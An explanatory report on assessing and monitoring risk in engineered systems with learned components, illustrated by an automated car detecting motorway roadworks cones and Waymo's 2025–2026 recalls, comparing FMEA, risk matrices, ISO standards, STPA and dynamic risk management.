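# Monitoring and managing risk in engineered systems that use AI

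## Risk, hazards and learned components

Risk management in engineering means finding out how a machine could hurt people or damage things, judging how likely and how bad each outcome would be, reducing the risks that are too high, and monitoring the machine in service to check those judgements. Railways, aircraft makers, chemical plants and hospitals all do it, using methods that go back decades. Those methods mostly assume that engineers wrote down what each part should do and can trace its behaviour back to the design. This assumption fails for learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Many vehicles, robots, medical devices and industrial plants now contain such components.

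One example illustrates most of the subject. An automated car is travelling on a motorway at 100 km/h. Ahead, a road crew is working behind a line of cones that closes the car's lane. A learned detector has to find the cones from camera images and laser-scanner readings early enough for the car to brake or change lane. Numbers in this example are illustrative unless attributed to a named source.

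On 18 May 2026, seven driverless taxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The taxis belonged to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, which described the events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator.

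### The basic terms

Harm is injury, death or damage. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some circumstances. Here, the hazard is the car travelling at speed in the closed lane, even if the lane happens to be empty and nobody gets hurt. The missed cones are a cause of the hazard. Engineers distinguish hazards from their causes because other causes, such as braking too late, can lead to the same hazard.

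Risk combines severity, which is how bad a harm would be, with likelihood, which is how probable it is. Likelihood depends partly on exposure, which is how often or for how long the system is in a situation where the hazard can arise. Suppose a car meets one closed lane in every 2,000 km of motorway, its detector misses one closure in 1,000, and one miss in 20 ends in a collision. Multiplying these gives one collision in 40 million km, so a fleet that covers 100 million km a year would have two or three such collisions a year on average. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

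The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the makers intend the system to work. "Motorways, in daylight, without heavy rain" is an ODD, but a loose one, because it doesn't specify whether roadworks are included. ODDs are often this loose. Participants at an expert seminar called the industry's lack of specification and consistency in ODDs a critical issue (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024, *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*).

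### The risk management cycle

ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, describes a cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating, treating and monitoring risk. Engineers of safety-critical machines follow a longer version of this cycle. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists steps from hazard analysis and risk assessment through mitigation, safety requirements and testing to monitoring in service.

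For the car, identification produces an entry such as "car travels at speed in a closed lane", together with its possible causes. Analysis estimates the likelihood and severity, often using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works through the ways each part can fail. Evaluation compares the result with the risk the company is prepared to accept. If the company accepts at most one such collision in 200 million km, the estimate of one in 40 million km is five times the limit, so the risk needs treatment.

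Choosing a limit like that is harder than doing the arithmetic. In *Closing the gaps*, their study of automated driving safety, Burton and McDermid (2023) point out that ISO 21448, the main automotive standard for hazards of this type, gives no guidance on setting the limit in numbers.

Treatment can remove the hazard, make it rarer or make it less harmful. The company might add a daily feed of planned closures, so that its cars leave the lane long before the cones. If the feed covers four closures in five, the cars rely on the detector alone for one closure per 10,000 km instead of one per 2,000 km, and the collision rate falls to one in 200 million km, which just meets the limit. Monitoring then means checking, for as long as the cars are in use, that the figures used in this calculation are still accurate.

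A risk register records all of this, one entry per risk, so that somebody owns each risk and later readers can see why the company accepted it. An entry for the cones might look like this:

| Field | Entry (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Car travels at speed in a lane closed with cones |
| Causes | Detector misses the cones; path-planning software gives another danger priority |
| Severity | Death or serious injury of a road worker or passenger |
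| Likelihood before treatment | One collision in 40 million km |
| Limit | One collision in 200 million km |
| Treatment | Daily feed of planned closures |
| Residual risk | One collision in 200 million km |
| Owner and review | Head of motorway operations; monthly, and after every entry into a closed lane |

In 2026 Waymo went through this cycle for a hazard much like the one in this entry. The company told NHTSA that on 20 April its Field Safety Committee began reviewing six events in Phoenix in which cars had passed ramp-closure signs and driven into planned construction zones. The committee restricted freeway driving until the company had put operational measures in place, and restricted it again after the May events involving seven Bay Area cars. On 16 June Waymo began releasing new software that improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority relative to other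 freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

Waymo's cars continued to enter closed freeway lanes after the company changed its operating scope to reduce their exposure to closures. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 such entries since 1 October, three of them only days after the change. Waymo says none of those three led to a collision or an injury. In early November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo has issued a second recall for closed lanes and was still working on the remedy when it announced the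 recall (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

Narrowing the ODD, which looks like the safest treatment available, still requires the car to recognize conditions outside the ODD. The car can avoid a road closure that somebody has entered in a database, but to avoid one that a crew set up an hour ago, it has to detect the closure itself, which it does unreliably. More generally, the National Academies point out that a function that checks whether a car is inside its ODD will also make errors if it relies on a learned component.

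### What a learned component changes

Waymo's filing does not specify how much of the problem lay in learned components. It describes the defect as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the construction zone. But the cycle is harder to run on a learned component for five general reasons, and the cones illustrate each of them.

Testing needs a statement of what counts as correct, and no complete statement exists for a learned component. The detector's requirement might read "detect lane closures" without settling whether that includes one cone on the hard shoulder, a toppled cone, or a stack of cones on the back of a lorry. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study for the UK's nuclear regulator, points out that if engineers could state the right answer for every possible input, they could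 probably program it directly and would not need AI. The training examples serve as the specification instead, and they are always incomplete because nobody can collect an image of every cone in every light. Engineers have to assume that the detector behaves smoothly between the examples, so that if it finds a cone at 80 m and at 100 m, it will also find one at 90 m. Adelard's engineers doubt that this assumption is safe, because the output of such models often has odd exceptions between neighbouring inputs. A passed test is therefore only weak evidence about similar cases. Burton and McDermid call the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they have managed to specify the "semantic gap".

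A detector also fails differently from a brake pad. Pads wear out at different times in different cars, and reliability engineers have dealt with that sort of failure for a century. When the detector misses a line of cones against a low sun, nothing in the car is broken. ISO 21448 calls the low sun a triggering condition, a scenario or input that reveals an insufficiency in the system, and every car with the same software has the same insufficiency. If seven cars each had an independent one in 1,000 chance of missing a closure, all seven would miss it once in 10²¹ tries. If they share the insufficiency and meet the same cones in the same light, all seven are almost as likely to miss the closure as one is. Waymo's recall notice listed the defect as present in 100% of the 3,871 affected vehicles. Because copies of a detector share the same insufficiency, running a second copy on the same images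 adds almost no protection, whereas a second brake circuit adds a lot.

Adelard accepts that such failures are systematic in principle but recommends treating them as random in practice, because nobody can list the inputs that cause them. That seems a fair compromise, but it means that a figure like "one miss in 1,000" depends on the mix of closures as well as on the detector.

The overall miss rate can hide much higher rates in some conditions. The National Academies explain that learning methods keep the average error low by doing best on common cases, and make more mistakes on rare ones. Suppose nine closures in ten are in daylight, where the detector misses one in 10,000. For the overall rate to be one in 1,000, it must miss about one in 110 of the night-time closures, some ninety times as many. A risk register entry with a single likelihood would conceal this difference, and a lot of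 motorway work is done at night. Other weak spots may be less obvious than darkness. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. A cone detector could similarly rely on the lorry with the flashing arrow that usually stands behind the cones, and do badly at a closure where the lorry has not yet arrived.

The mix of conditions can also change. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a component meets in operation and the data it was trained and tested on, and the National Academies trace it to three causes. The training data may have had gaps, such as no cones in snow; they may have come partly from simulation, where cones are cleaner than real ones; or rare cases may become common. For example, using the numbers above, if the road authority moves more of its work to the night, so that four closures in ten are in darkness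 instead of one in ten, the overall miss rate rises from 1 to 3.7 in 1,000. The residual risk, which had just met the limit of one collision in 200 million km, rises to about one in 54 million km, even though the detector has not changed. The company can also cause a shift by sending its cars somewhere new. Waymo had expanded its freeway driving only the year before the construction-zone recall, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Cars will also meet things that did not exist when the engineers collected their data, such as a new type of barrier. Detecting novelty is itself a learned skill with an error rate, and no test before release can establish that the novelties engineers thought of resemble the ones cars will meet.

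The remaining difficulty is repair. If a conventional program mishandles one case, a programmer can often change the few lines concerned and retest mainly around them. A learned component has no such lines, and retraining it on more pictures of night-time cones can alter its response to every other picture, including the daylight cones it used to find. Adelard considers it infeasible to predict the effect for any but the simplest models. All the testing therefore has to start again, even for a locked model, which does not change in service until its maker releases a new version. The problem is worse for a component that goes on learning as it drives, because its makers would have to show that every change it could undergo is safe, which Adelard thinks is usually impossible.

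Waymo's school-bus recall shows that changing one part of a system can cause a fault in another. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that kept them from blocking school buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. (The filing does not specify whether the new predictor was a learned one.) After the change, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. All 3,067 driverless cars had the software. Waymo's field monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, and the company rolled out a corrected version between 5 and 17 November. The Straits Times reported that the regulator opened an inquiry a year later into whether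 the correction had worked, since most of the violations had happened after it. Some regulators therefore want a say in updates as well as in the first release.

### Two meanings of confidence

People who work on these systems use the word "confidence" for two things, and mixing them up causes trouble. One is a confidence value, which is a machine's estimate of how likely an output is to be correct or a task is to succeed. For example, an object detector might report "cone, 0.97". Such values are well calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so 97 in 100 of the objects labelled "cone, 0.97" should be cones.

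Claim confidence is how strongly the evidence supports a claim about the system, such as "the detector misses fewer than one closure in 1,000". People judge it from test results and arguments. About 3,000 test closures with no misses would support that claim at the usual 95% level, provided that the test closures resemble those on the road. Burton and McDermid make a similar distinction between technical uncertainty, about how the system will perform, and assurance uncertainty, about whether the argument for its safety is complete and valid.

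A detector's confidence value and the engineers' claim confidence can support opposite conclusions. A detector may report 0.99 for "empty lane" when the input shows a type of lane closure it never learned to detect, which makes the value worthless. Engineers may also have excellent evidence that a detector is mediocre, and so have high claim confidence that the car needs another safeguard.

Engineers have six main ways of managing these risks. They can score the risk before release, recalculate it while the system runs, attach a confidence value to each output, attach one to each whole task, limit what the learned component can do, or maintain a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe) and track it with measured indicators. A company can combine several. Advocates of these methods disagree about how much anyone can know before release, and about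 whether to trust a learned component's estimate of its own reliability at all in conditions it was not trained for. Those who would not trust it prefer to put the effort into the parts around the component.

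## Scoring risk before release

Scoring risk before release is the oldest of the six approaches. The system goes into service only after engineers have scored its hazards and reduced the high-scoring ones until the residual risk is acceptable.

Scoring risk before release is safer because mistakes engineers make on paper and on a test track don't endanger the public. Waymo, by contrast, found out about its freeway problem from driverless cars in live traffic. Engineers can also still change things that become expensive to change later, such as the position of the cameras or the range of the laser scanner.

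Scores also show which improvements would reduce risk most. Only one closure in ten is at night, but the cone detector does so much worse in the dark that halving its night-time miss rate would remove about 45% of all misses. Halving the daylight rate would remove less than 5%. A team that hasn't calculated this could easily spend a year working on daylight pictures because it has more of them.

Other people can check a written score. For example, a regulator or a new head of motorway operations can see that "one miss in 1,000" came from tests with hardly any night work, and can object before release. The EU AI Act's duty to manage risk in high-risk systems relies on such records.

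### Three scores for the same cones

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divide it into four steps. Analysts set the scope, list the ways each part can fail, work out the causes and effects of each failure, and then rate the failure.

The team rates each failure for severity, occurrence and detection, usually from 1 to 10. Severity is how bad the worst effect would be, and occurrence is how often the failure happens. Detection is how likely the maker's own checks are to miss the failure before it reaches a customer, so a 10 means that no check would catch it. The team multiplies the three ratings to get the risk priority number and starts with the failure that has the highest one.

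An analyst might rate the missed cones 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 6 for detection. The severity is 9 because a road worker could die, and the detection rating is 6 because the test track has few night-time closures. The risk priority number is 9 × 4 × 6 = 216. Suppose the same detector also sometimes reports cones that aren't there, making the car brake hard and giving passengers sore necks. The analyst rates this 6 on all three scales, which also makes 216.

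Few people would give the risk to the road worker and the risk of sore necks equal priority. The ratings are only ranks, and a severity of 8 is not necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 4, so it is unclear what the product of the ratings measures. Car makers have largely accepted this criticism. In 2019 the American and German industry bodies replaced the risk priority number in their joint FMEA handbook with a table that gives severity the most weight, which would rank the risk to the road worker above the risk of sore necks.

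A risk matrix rates each hazard only on severity and likelihood, and doesn't multiply the ratings. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) uses one from MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard. Its columns are four levels of severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (negligible), and its rows are five levels of likelihood, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The label of a hazard's cell, such as 1A or 3D, is its hazard risk index.

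The cone hazard could kill a road worker, so its severity is catastrophic and it belongs in column 1. The row depends on the chance of a collision, which in turn depends on the period the analyst counts over. Khlaaf's "occasional" band, row C, runs from one chance in 1,000 to one in ten. If each car covers 100,000 km a year and there is one collision in 40 million km, the chance per car is one in 400 a year, which is occasional, and the index is 1C. With the daily feed of planned closures, the chance falls to one in 2,000 a year and the index becomes 1D. Over a car's five-year life, the chances are one in 80 without the feed and one in 400 with it. Both are occasional, so the index stays at 1C even though the feed removes four-fifths of the risk.

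Under ISO 26262, the automotive standard for hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software, engineers rate severity from S0 to S3, exposure from E0 to E4, and controllability from C0 to C3. Controllability is how easily the driver or other people nearby could still prevent the harm, and C3 means that they mostly couldn't. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard sets out the levels in a table, which can be reproduced by adding the three numbers. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, and anything lower calls only for ordinary quality management.

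Hitting a road worker at speed has a severity rating of S3. A car that covers 100,000 km a year and meets a closure every 2,000 km meets about one a week. Its exposure rating is therefore E3, which means at least monthly but not on nearly every drive. Controllability is C3 because there is no driver to take over and the worker has little chance to jump clear. The three ratings add up to 9, so the hazard is classed as ASIL C.

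| Method | Ratings for the missed cones | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Severity 9, occurrence 4, detection 6 | Risk priority number 216, out of a possible 1,000 |
| Hazard risk index | Catastrophic, occasional | 1C |
| ISO 26262 | S3, E3, C3 | ASIL C |

Unlike the other two scores, an ASIL has no term for how likely the software is to fail. Engineers assume that it could, and the ASIL letter sets how strictly they have to develop and test it. This works fairly well for code that people wrote. At level C, for example, the standard highly recommends tests that exercise every branch of the program. A neural network has hardly any branches, because every picture goes through much the same arithmetic, so a few pictures will exercise them all and reveal almost nothing. Khlaaf points out that the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Strict control over the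 design therefore gives much less assurance about behaviour than it does for ordinary software.

### When nothing has failed

ISO 26262 is about faults, but a detector can miss cones against a low sun without having a fault. ISO 21448 covers such cases. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. The aim is to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable.

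The engineers first describe what the function should do and where, and identify the hazards. Then they look for weaknesses in the design and for triggering conditions that would expose them. For the cones they might list a low sun, spray from lorries, worn reflective bands, a cone lying flat, and a closure that the lorry with the flashing arrow hasn't reached yet. To deal with these known scenarios, they test the car in each one, and where it does badly they improve the detector, add a sensor or narrow the ODD.

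Engineers search for unknown hazards with long test drives and randomly varied simulations. The search can't be complete, because even ten conditions with three values each make 59,049 combinations. Driving long distances can't replace it either. To show at the usual 95% level that collisions are rarer than one in 200 million km, the company would have to drive about 600 million km without a collision, which would take its whole fleet six years. The quality of the analysis therefore depends heavily on whether someone thinks of the hazards that are missing from it.

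In December 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which extends both automotive standards to components that use AI. ISO issues a PAS, or publicly available specification, when it wants a document in use before a full standard is ready. The main addition is that engineers specify, design, check and maintain data much as they would a mechanical part. For the cone detector, they work out from the hazard what the pictures have to contain, such as night-time closures with no lorry. They also analyse how the data could cause harm. For example, if labellers skipped cones that were lying flat, the detector has learned to ignore them, and a test set with the same omission will not reveal the problem. The specification also calls for an argument, with evidence, that the component meets its safety requirements.

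The National Academies recommend a similar approach called scenario-driven development. The team divides the ODD into a catalogue of scenarios and sets an accuracy target for each, with lower error rates where the harm would be worse. Training can then penalise a missed cone at night more heavily than one in daylight. This seems the most useful link between scoring and a learned component, since the score changes what the component learns. A separate team collects its own test data. The report also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently, because close agreement between them suggests that the requirements are right.

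### How far engineers have tested the newer methods

Several groups have adapted the older methods to AI, and their evidence is thin.

Khlaaf proposes a hazard register with additional columns. Besides the description, trigger and effects, each entry states the application, the people involved, the part of the system where the problem enters, any legally protected characteristic at stake (such as race or disability) and the assets affected. Khlaaf calls these categories an operational design domain (ODD), extending the term well beyond conditions such as roads and weather. The analyst considers every category, including those that seem irrelevant, and asks what could go wrong when they combine. One sample entry describes a skin cancer classifier that performs worse on darker skin because the training data under-represents it. In another, a programming error sets a car's speed limit to "not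 a number" and the car accelerates out of control.

Going through the columns would probably help an analyst with the cones, because "People involved" should lead them to consider the road crew, who never agreed to take part. But the paper has three sample entries and no trial, so it can't show whether analysts who use the columns find more hazards than those who don't. Khlaaf also leaves estimating likelihoods outside the paper's scope, although the hazard risk index at the end of each row requires a likelihood estimate.

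*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, presents a checklist based on the ISO 21448 idea of a function that falls short of its purpose. It lists 24 "AI hazards", which are usually called causes of hazards, including wrong labels, poor coverage of rare cases and data drift. At each stage of development, the team picks the items that apply, sets a measure and a pass mark for each, and treats any that fail.

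They tried the framework on a neural network that looks for a type of ground fault in power lines that can start wildfires. They interviewed the project's lead data scientist and domain expert in three sessions totaling four hours, and the paper describes four of the 24 items. The team ruled out discriminatory bias because the data contained only voltages and currents. For robustness, they planned to test the network on disturbed signals and retrain it if its performance fell too far, but they give no measurements. The trial showed that two people could work through part of the list in four hours, but it did not make the network safer. The paper nonetheless concludes that the case showed the framework's effectiveness.

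Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, go furthest with numbers. They sorted AI failures into 29 groups using the AI Incident Database, a public collection that they put at over 1,200 incidents, and gave each group a single score between 0 and 1. The formula starts with likelihood L and impact I, both scaled to run from 0 to 1:

U = 1 − e^(−3LI)

Score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R

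C stands for the sensitivity of the setting, G for the level of regulation and oversight, T for technical exposure, E for how widely people can reach the system, and R for the risk left after safeguards. Prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into a language model's input, has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4, both out of 5. So LI is 0.8, U is 0.909, and the score is 0.756, in the "high" band.

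In the demonstration, all 29 groups belong to the same imaginary office assistant, so C, G, T, E and R are the same for all of them and together contribute 0.4375. The two groups with a likelihood of zero therefore score 0.438, and a group with the maximum likelihood and impact, 5 for each, would score 0.770. No failure of that assistant can reach the "critical" band, which starts at 0.85, or the "minimal" band, which is below 0.30. Because only LI varies, the formula ranks the groups exactly as multiplying likelihood by impact would.

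U also rises steeply at first and then flattens, although Muhammad and colleagues want severe combinations of likelihood and impact to stand out. Raising the product of the two from 0 to 5 (out of 25) adds 0.451 to U, whereas raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.041. The G term is odd too, because a company that submits to outside audits gets a higher value and so a higher risk score.

The likelihoods are even weaker. They are based on how often each kind of incident appears in the database, which depends on what journalists and volunteers report, and there is no count of how often the systems ran without incident. Muhammad and colleagues acknowledge that incidents are under-reported and that the impact ratings rely on expert judgement. The printed counts for the 29 groups also add up to only 624, though the paper describes sorting all of the 1,200 or more incidents. Muhammad and colleagues tested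 the scores by varying the inputs slightly at random for ten of the groups, and the scores barely moved, as would be expected from such small changes. They did not check whether high-scoring groups go on to cause more harm, which somebody deciding where to spend money would want to know.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) look closely at the person who has to act on the output, which none of the methods above does. ("Left shifting" means doing work earlier in a project.) They draw the activities of the person and the machine side by side, mark each point where one passes something to the other, and ask a fixed set of questions about it. They ask whether the output is accurate, whether it has a consistent bias, whether the same input always gives the same output, and whether a small change in the input causes a large change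 in the output. They also ask how the system expresses uncertainty and whether its performance declines gradually near the edge of its ODD. Then they trace each possible failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

Larwood and colleagues illustrate their method with an imaginary assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. If the recommendation keeps changing or takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore it, or may accept it without understanding it. These are different hazards, and an analysis of the software alone would miss both. The same could happen to somebody in a control room whose screen keeps switching between showing a car's lane as open and as closed. Larwood and colleagues report no trial of the method, so its questions are best treated as an agenda for a design meeting.

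### Cox: a matrix can rank risks backwards

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that a risk matrix can rank risks in the wrong order and sometimes does worse than chance.

A risk matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a matrix might score likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and rate a risk low if both scores are below 0.5, high if both are above it, and medium otherwise. Braking for imaginary cones might have a likelihood of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15, and driving into an empty closed lane a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives 0.09 for the cones and 0.14 for the closed lane, so the closed lane is the larger risk by more than half. But the matrix rates the closed lane low and the cones medium.

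Likelihood and severity add up to 0.75 in both cases, and Cox's own example covers every risk with that sum. Those in a medium cell all have a product below 0.125, while those in the low cell all have a product of 0.125 or more. A manager who used the matrix to choose the larger of a medium and a low risk would therefore pick the smaller one every time, whereas choosing at random would be right half the time. The pattern is plausible, since more common dangers tend to be less severe, if only because companies fix or abandon anything that is both common and severe.

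Cox also worked out the conditions a risk matrix must meet to guarantee that no risk rated high is smaller than one rated low. Medium cells must separate the high cells from the low ones. And no cell in the lowest row of likelihood can be rated high, however severe the harm, because that row includes likelihoods close to zero. Safety engineers may object to this second condition because much of their work concerns rare disasters.

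People who use matrices can fairly reply that most of them want to know whether a project engineer or the chief executive has to sign for a risk, which doesn't require an exact order. They can also reduce ranking errors by choosing better bands. If every band of likelihood and of severity is ten times the one below, and the team rates each cell by adding its row and column numbers, two cells can be in the wrong order only if their sums differ by 1. But this requires measuring severity on a proportional scale, so the team has to decide, for example, how many broken legs equal one death, and most teams are reluctant to put that in writing.

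The reply doesn't justify using the matrix where better figures exist. A company that knows its cars will have one collision in 40 million km should compare that rate directly with its limit, without converting it to a letter category. For hazards with no figures, the matrix is a reasonable way to start a discussion among people who know the system.

### Leveson: the likelihoods are guesses

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, makes the more basic objection that nobody can honestly estimate the likelihood of a software error before a system has run. Software does the same thing every time it gets the same input and doesn't wear out like a brake pad, so the chance of a failure is the chance that a bad input turns up. If the designers knew which inputs were bad, they would have fixed the program.

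The cone example contains such a guess. Engineers often work out a likelihood with a fault tree, which starts from the hazard and branches down to the events that could combine to cause it. A bow-tie diagram adds the consequences on the other side. One branch for the cones requires both that the closure is missing from the daily feed and that the detector misses the cones. Multiplying the rates of these events and the chance of a collision gives the risk register's figure of one in 200 million km.

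But the register lists a second cause, in which the path-planning software detects the cones and gives priority to another danger. The figure omits this branch of the tree because nobody had a probability for it. If the planner makes this error at one closure in 1,000, the true risk is one collision in 100 million km, twice the limit.

Leveson's alternative, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), does not use likelihoods. It treats an accident as a failure of control, and analysts use it to identify commands that would be dangerous whether or not any part has broken.

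The analysts start with the losses, in this case the death or injury of a road worker or passenger, and the hazard that leads to them, the car travelling at speed in a closed lane. They then draw a diagram of who controls what. The driving software controls the brakes and steering and gets its information about the road from the detector. The operations centre controls where the cars may drive and gets its information from the road authority.

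Next they take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA offers four ways:

- The software doesn't give the command. The lane is closed and the car doesn't leave it.
- The software gives the command when it shouldn't. The car moves into the closed lane to get round a slow lorry.
- The command comes too early or too late. At 100 km/h, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 64 m to stop, so a command to brake 40 m before the cones is too late.
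- The command stops too soon or lasts too long. The car slows for the first cones, loses sight of the rest behind a van and speeds up again.

The last step is to write causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could arise. The detector may miss the cones, or it may detect them but the planner may drop them because it doesn't retain detections from two seconds earlier. The crew may also have started early, while the operations centre still had the road marked as open. Each scenario leads to a requirement, such as "treat the lane as closed until the car has passed the end of the works".

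In two of these three scenarios, the detector works perfectly, so an FMEA of the detector's failure modes wouldn't include them, although an FMEA of the planner might. Both scenarios are realistic, since Waymo's recall notice listed wrong priorities as a possible cause.

Khlaaf takes a similar view of FMEA, which assumes that parts fail at random and at measurable rates. Khlaaf would keep it for hardware and use system-level methods for the rest of the system.

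In an experiment by Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, students found more distinct software safety requirements with STPA than with fault trees or FMEA, but STPA took them longer. Both differences were statistically significant. The experiment randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, all with some experience of software in machines, into three groups of seven. They applied the methods to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and the equipment that warns pilots of a collision with another aircraft. They worked on paper so that the quality of the software tools wouldn't affect the result. The students rated the three methods about equally for ease of use, clarity and how well they applied to software.

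That is decent evidence for STPA on conventional software, but it has limits. The participants were beginners, and none of the three systems had a learned component. Counting requirements also gives a trivial one the same weight as a life-saving one, and a method that produces more of them will naturally take more time. Sulaman and co-authors compared FMEA and STPA in a case study of a forward collision avoidance system, which is closer to the cones, and got similar results from both. Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's usual process on an aircraft's wheel brakes and reported that STPA found hazards that the usual process had missed, but they were testing their own method. On this evidence, a company would be unwise to drop FMEA and would have good reason to add STPA wherever software makes the decisions.

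People who score risks have two answers to Leveson. One is that a list of scenarios without likelihoods doesn't show where to begin. STPA can produce dozens of scenarios for a single motorway function, and someone with a limited budget has to choose among them. Leveson seems to accept the need for some ranking, since she wrote *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019).

Failure rates are easier to measure for learned components than for hand-written rules. Nobody can run the planner's rules through a representative sample of all possible situations, but engineers can show a cone detector 3,000 road closures and count the misses. Adelard advises treating such failures as random in practice, which lets engineers use the miss rate to score risk. The score still assumes that closures on the road are like those in the test. A careful team can at least record that assumption beside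 the score and use leading indicators to watch for signs that it no longer holds.

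## Recalculating risk during operation

A miss rate that engineers calculate before release is an average, so it is too high for a clear afternoon and too low for a wet night. Engineers have traditionally designed for the worst case, which can make an autonomous machine nearly useless.

Suppose that on a wet night the car detects cones only from 40 m away and brakes at 4 m/s². To stop within 40 m, it can travel at no more than 64 km/h. If its makers set that as the maximum speed for all conditions, the car will be limited to 64 km/h even on a dry motorway at noon, with lorries coming up behind it, but a maximum that suits clear daylight would be unsafe on wet nights.

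Some researchers therefore want the system to assess its own risk as it runs. In *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems*, Schneider, Reich and colleagues (2024) at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Germany object mainly that worst-case assumptions reduce performance. Weiss and Trapp (2019) argue in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* that such assumptions make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at a reasonable cost. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee put more weight on safety. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a Vanderbilt thesis, starts from the problem that operating conditions often violate design assumptions, which can raise the risk while the system is running.

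### The cycle of dynamic risk management

In dynamic risk assessment, a system calculates its current risk while it operates. Schneider and colleagues make this the first step of what they call dynamic risk management, a cycle the system repeats for as long as it runs.

In this first step, the car estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be if it carried on as planned or did something else, such as changing lane. The estimate depends on the surroundings as well as on the car. A failed side camera adds a lot of risk on a busy motorway but very little in an empty car park. A car that can tell these situations apart can keep going with some faults that would otherwise force it to stop.

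Next, the car assesses what it can currently do safely by checking the health of its sensors and brakes, the weather, and the uncertainty in its learned components' outputs. Fraunhofer's method for this step is called conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts. Before release, engineers write down what a system guarantees under each of several sets of conditions, and independent experts check the argument behind each guarantee. In operation, the system only has to check which conditions hold. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The baler's maker doesn't know which tractor a farmer will use, so the tractor reports its guarantees when the farmer connects the two, and the baler can set a maximum speed to match.

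The car then chooses the behaviour that performs best while keeping the risk acceptable. It might slow down, leave a longer gap or avoid a lane change. It repeats the calculation when conditions change, such as when the rain stops or a sensor gets dirty.

### Physical measures and Bayesian networks

The simplest measures of current risk come from physics. Time to collision is the gap to an object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car doing 100 km/h that is 80 m from a stationary cone has a time to collision of 2.9 seconds. The measure is quick to calculate, but it assumes that speeds stay constant. If one car follows 5 m behind another and both are doing 100 km/h, the gap isn't closing, so the time to collision is infinite.

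Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that engineers at Mobileye published in 2017, allows for the car in front braking hard. The minimum gap is the distance the following car needs to react and stop, minus the distance the front car needs to stop:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v and u are the speeds of the following and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, and a is the following car's maximum acceleration during that time. The following car brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car at a rate of at most B. If both cars are travelling at 100 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap is 35 m. If a wet road reduces b to 4 m/s², the gap increases to 69 m.

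Makers usually set these values during development. A car with the wet-road value would leave 69 m on a dry road, and other drivers would keep pulling into the space. Schneider and colleagues point out that people often break the RSS rules in ordinary driving, so a car that follows them strictly can be too cautious, which isn't necessarily safer. They suggest that dynamic risk management could adjust the values as conditions change.

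Time to collision and minimum gap can be calculated only for objects that the car has detected, so they don't cover a cone that the detector misses. Schneider and colleagues also object that physical measures leave out knowledge of how road users interact. For example, a human driver who notices a van stuck behind a slow lorry expects the van to pull out.

Fraunhofer's SINADRA (Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment) adds this kind of knowledge with a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities in which arrows run from causes to effects, and each quantity has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. When the car observes some of the quantities, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the rest.

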